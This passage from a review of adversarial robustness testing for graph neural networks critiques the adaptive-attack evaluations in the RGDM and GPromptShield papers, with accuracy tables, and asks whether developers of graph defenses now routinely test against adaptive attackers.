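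Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacking the graph first and defending it afterwards may not reflect an attacker who knows the defense, so they ran an adaptive Metattack on the enlarged graph. This attacker knows the whole method and can also change the links of the artificial nodes. It can make as many edge changes as the ordinary 25% attack, which is 1,267 on Cora.

In another version, the attacker also differentiates through the step that selects edges. That step makes yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful gradient, so the attacker replaces them with a smooth curve when computing the gradient.

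The table shows accuracy in percent at the 25% budget. RGDM here means SG-GSR with RGDM added.

| Graph | SG-GSR, ordinary | RGDM, ordinary | SG-GSR, adaptive | RGDM, adaptive | SG-GSR, through edge selection | RGDM, through edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 77.8 | 79.1 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 73.4 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| PolBlogs | 87.8 | 88.8 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 86.6 |
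| Pubmed | 87.2 | 88.6 | 84.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 86.3 |

RGDM keeps its lead over SG-GSR in every case. Under the simpler adaptive attack, the differences are statistically significant on all four graphs over ten runs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come only from attacking the graph before the defense is applied, but they add that tests at one attack budget can't show that RGDM is immune to every adaptive attack.

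Under the adaptive attack, SG-GSR loses 2.3 to 3.2 points more than under the ordinary attack, and RGDM loses 1.2 to 1.9 points more. RGDM's advantage on Cora therefore grows from 1.3 to 3.0 points, although one would expect an attack tailored to RGDM to shrink it. The artificial nodes may really make the classifier harder to attack, or the attack may not be well fitted to RGDM.

The adaptive test may not reflect a real poisoning attack well, because the attacker changes the graph only after RGDM has produced its artificial nodes. In a real poisoning attack, the changes come earlier, and the autoencoder and the diffusion model both have to learn from the altered graph. An attacker who knew the method could look for edges that make it generate misleading nodes, such as nodes labeled as one class but linked mostly to another. The test omits this kind of attack, though it gives the attacker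 access to artificial nodes that a real attacker could not change.

The route may be important. When Wang and colleagues used an earlier generator, DoG, to add nodes to graphs attacked by ordinary Metattack, SG-GSR became less accurate on all four datasets, with accuracy on Cora falling from 77.8% to 75.6%. So edges chosen without knowledge of the generator can be enough to make the added nodes harmful. RGDM's generator performs better with those edges, but nobody has reported how it performs with edges chosen to mislead it.

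It is also unclear how far the search takes the classifier into account. Wang and colleagues write that the attacker knows SG-GSR but optimizes "the Metattack surrogate", which in the original attack is a simplified GCN. If the surrogate is unchanged, the attack is still partly a transfer attack. The appendix also doesn't explain why the version of the attack that goes through edge selection lowers SG-GSR's accuracy by a further 0.3 points on every graph, even though SG-GSR alone doesn't contain RGDM's edge selection.

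Even so, RGDM's adaptive test is more informative than the ordinary one, because it lowered the upper bound on robustness on Cora from 79.1% to 76.9%. A next step could be to poison the graph before the generator trains, using several random seeds as in the 2022 attack on Pro-GNN.

### GPromptShield: other defenses' adaptive attacks

Song and colleagues start with a GNN already trained on a clean graph. Its weights stay fixed, and the user adapts it to a new task by adding learned vectors, called prompts, to the nodes' features. This needs few labels (five per class in the main experiments). An attacker who alters the graph during this adaptation can make the user learn misleading prompts.

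GPromptShield has two defenses against this. The first, the multi-defense prompt, gives separate vectors to nodes with few links, to nodes whose neighbors have dissimilar features, and to nodes on edges that a trained detector flags as suspicious. It also deletes edges between dissimilar nodes during training. The second, indirect amplification, trains a small network on the features alone and adds that network's most confident predictions to the training labels, much as STRG does.

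Song and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that suitable prompts exist. For an altered graph $\tilde A$, they seek prompts $P$ that restore the output on the clean graph:

$$f(\tilde A, X + P) = f(A, X)$$

They solve this equation for a simplified linear model, but the solution depends on exactly which edges the attacker changed, and a defender doesn't know that. The proof also inverts a matrix with one row per node and one column per prompt. Only a square matrix has an inverse, so this step needs as many prompts as nodes, but the method uses three or four. The proof therefore doesn't show that GPromptShield can undo an attack, and the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

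For the unit test, Song and colleagues used poisoned graphs made to attack GCN-SVD, GRAND, GNNGuard and GCN-Jaccard. The table gives accuracies on Citeseer for a GNN pretrained with GraphMAE, which hides node features and learns to reconstruct them. GPPT is an older prompt method with no protection against attacks.

| Method | Clean graph | Metattack, 25% of edges | Four sets of unit-test graphs |
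|---|---|---|---|
| GPPT | 61.7% | 46.9% | 33–47% |
| Multi-defense prompt | 62.9% | 58.8% | 53–57% |
| Indirect amplification | 59.7% | 60.6% | 63–66% |

The unit-test graphs lowered the multi-defense prompt's accuracy more than Metattack did, although their budget is at most 15%. This supports the idea that the collection is a harder test than ordinary transfer attacks. Indirect amplification was more accurate on the attacked graphs than on the clean one, which means that, as with KCES, the graphs contained no useful attack on it. With only 30 labeled papers, the choice of labels can also change accuracy by several points, and the results have no error bars.

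A similar comparison for Cora ML is difficult. The unit test's Cora ML graph has 2,485 nodes, but Song and colleagues list 2,810 for the one in their other experiments, so their clean accuracy may be for a different graph from the unit test's. They also don't say which budgets they used for the unit-test scores.

The GPromptShield paper describes its experiments on graphs made against other defenses, such as GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard, as tests under adaptive attack. The graphs made against GCN-Jaccard are adaptive attacks on GCN-Jaccard, but they are transfer attacks on GPromptShield because they were computed without considering its prompts. They are still partly suited to testing GPromptShield, since the attacks on GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard had to get past similarity filters, and GPromptShield also looks for edges between dissimilar nodes.

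The choice of graphs made the test easier than it could have been. Song and colleagues left out the graphs made against Pro-GNN and RGCN, even though those attacks had transferred best or nearly best under poisoning. They argued that the four defenses they used cover most design principles. The stored attacks were also computed for a training set of about 210 labeled papers on Citeseer, seven times as many as GPromptShield uses. Poisoning attacks tend to place their changes around labeled papers, so many of the changes may lie far from the few labeled papers GPromptShield uses.

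Song and colleagues advise against relying on hand-picked properties of clean graphs, which an informed attacker can preserve, but two of their three filters use the number of links and the similarity of neighbors. An attacker could try adding false edges between well-connected papers with similar words, and could train the same small network to predict which papers indirect amplification will select, but the unit test includes neither attack.

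### Whether the norm has changed

Two of the eight papers, Hou et al. and Wang et al., report an attack designed for the defense they propose, and a third paper uses the unit test. Two of the seven defenses re-tested in 2022 had also come with an adaptive attack by their own developers. These numbers are small, but they show no sign of a large change.

They can't rule one out either. The eight papers are neither a random sample nor a complete list, and none is from 2024. Two of the three from 2023 are as much about how attacks work as about new defenses, so their authors probably gave more thought to testing than most. Even if the sample were random, two papers out of eight would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

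Mujkanovic and colleagues categorized 49 papers in 2022 and concluded that virtually none of the existing work used adaptive attacks. Those papers would be a good starting point for measuring any change since then. Someone would have to go through a similar number of later papers from the same conferences and record which model each attack was computed on.

The two papers from 2026 show that some developers know of the criticism. Wang and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a limitation and report results against adaptive attacks alongside the ordinary ones. Song and colleagues repeat the argument that non-adaptive attacks make defenses look too good. Both groups still tested against attackers who had not searched for the weaknesses most specific to the new method.

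Conference requirements may not push developers much further. The RGDM paper includes the checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, the conference where the 2022 re-test appeared. The checklist's questions on experiments cover reproducibility, code, settings, error bars and computing resources. Authors are to state what kind of variation their error bars capture, which would reveal the use of a single stored graph. But none of these questions covers whether the developers of a defense have tried to break it.

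Individual reviewers can still ask for adaptive tests. Wang and colleagues say theirs addresses a "concern" about the usual procedure, which is how authors often write after a review, but they don't say whether a reviewer raised it.
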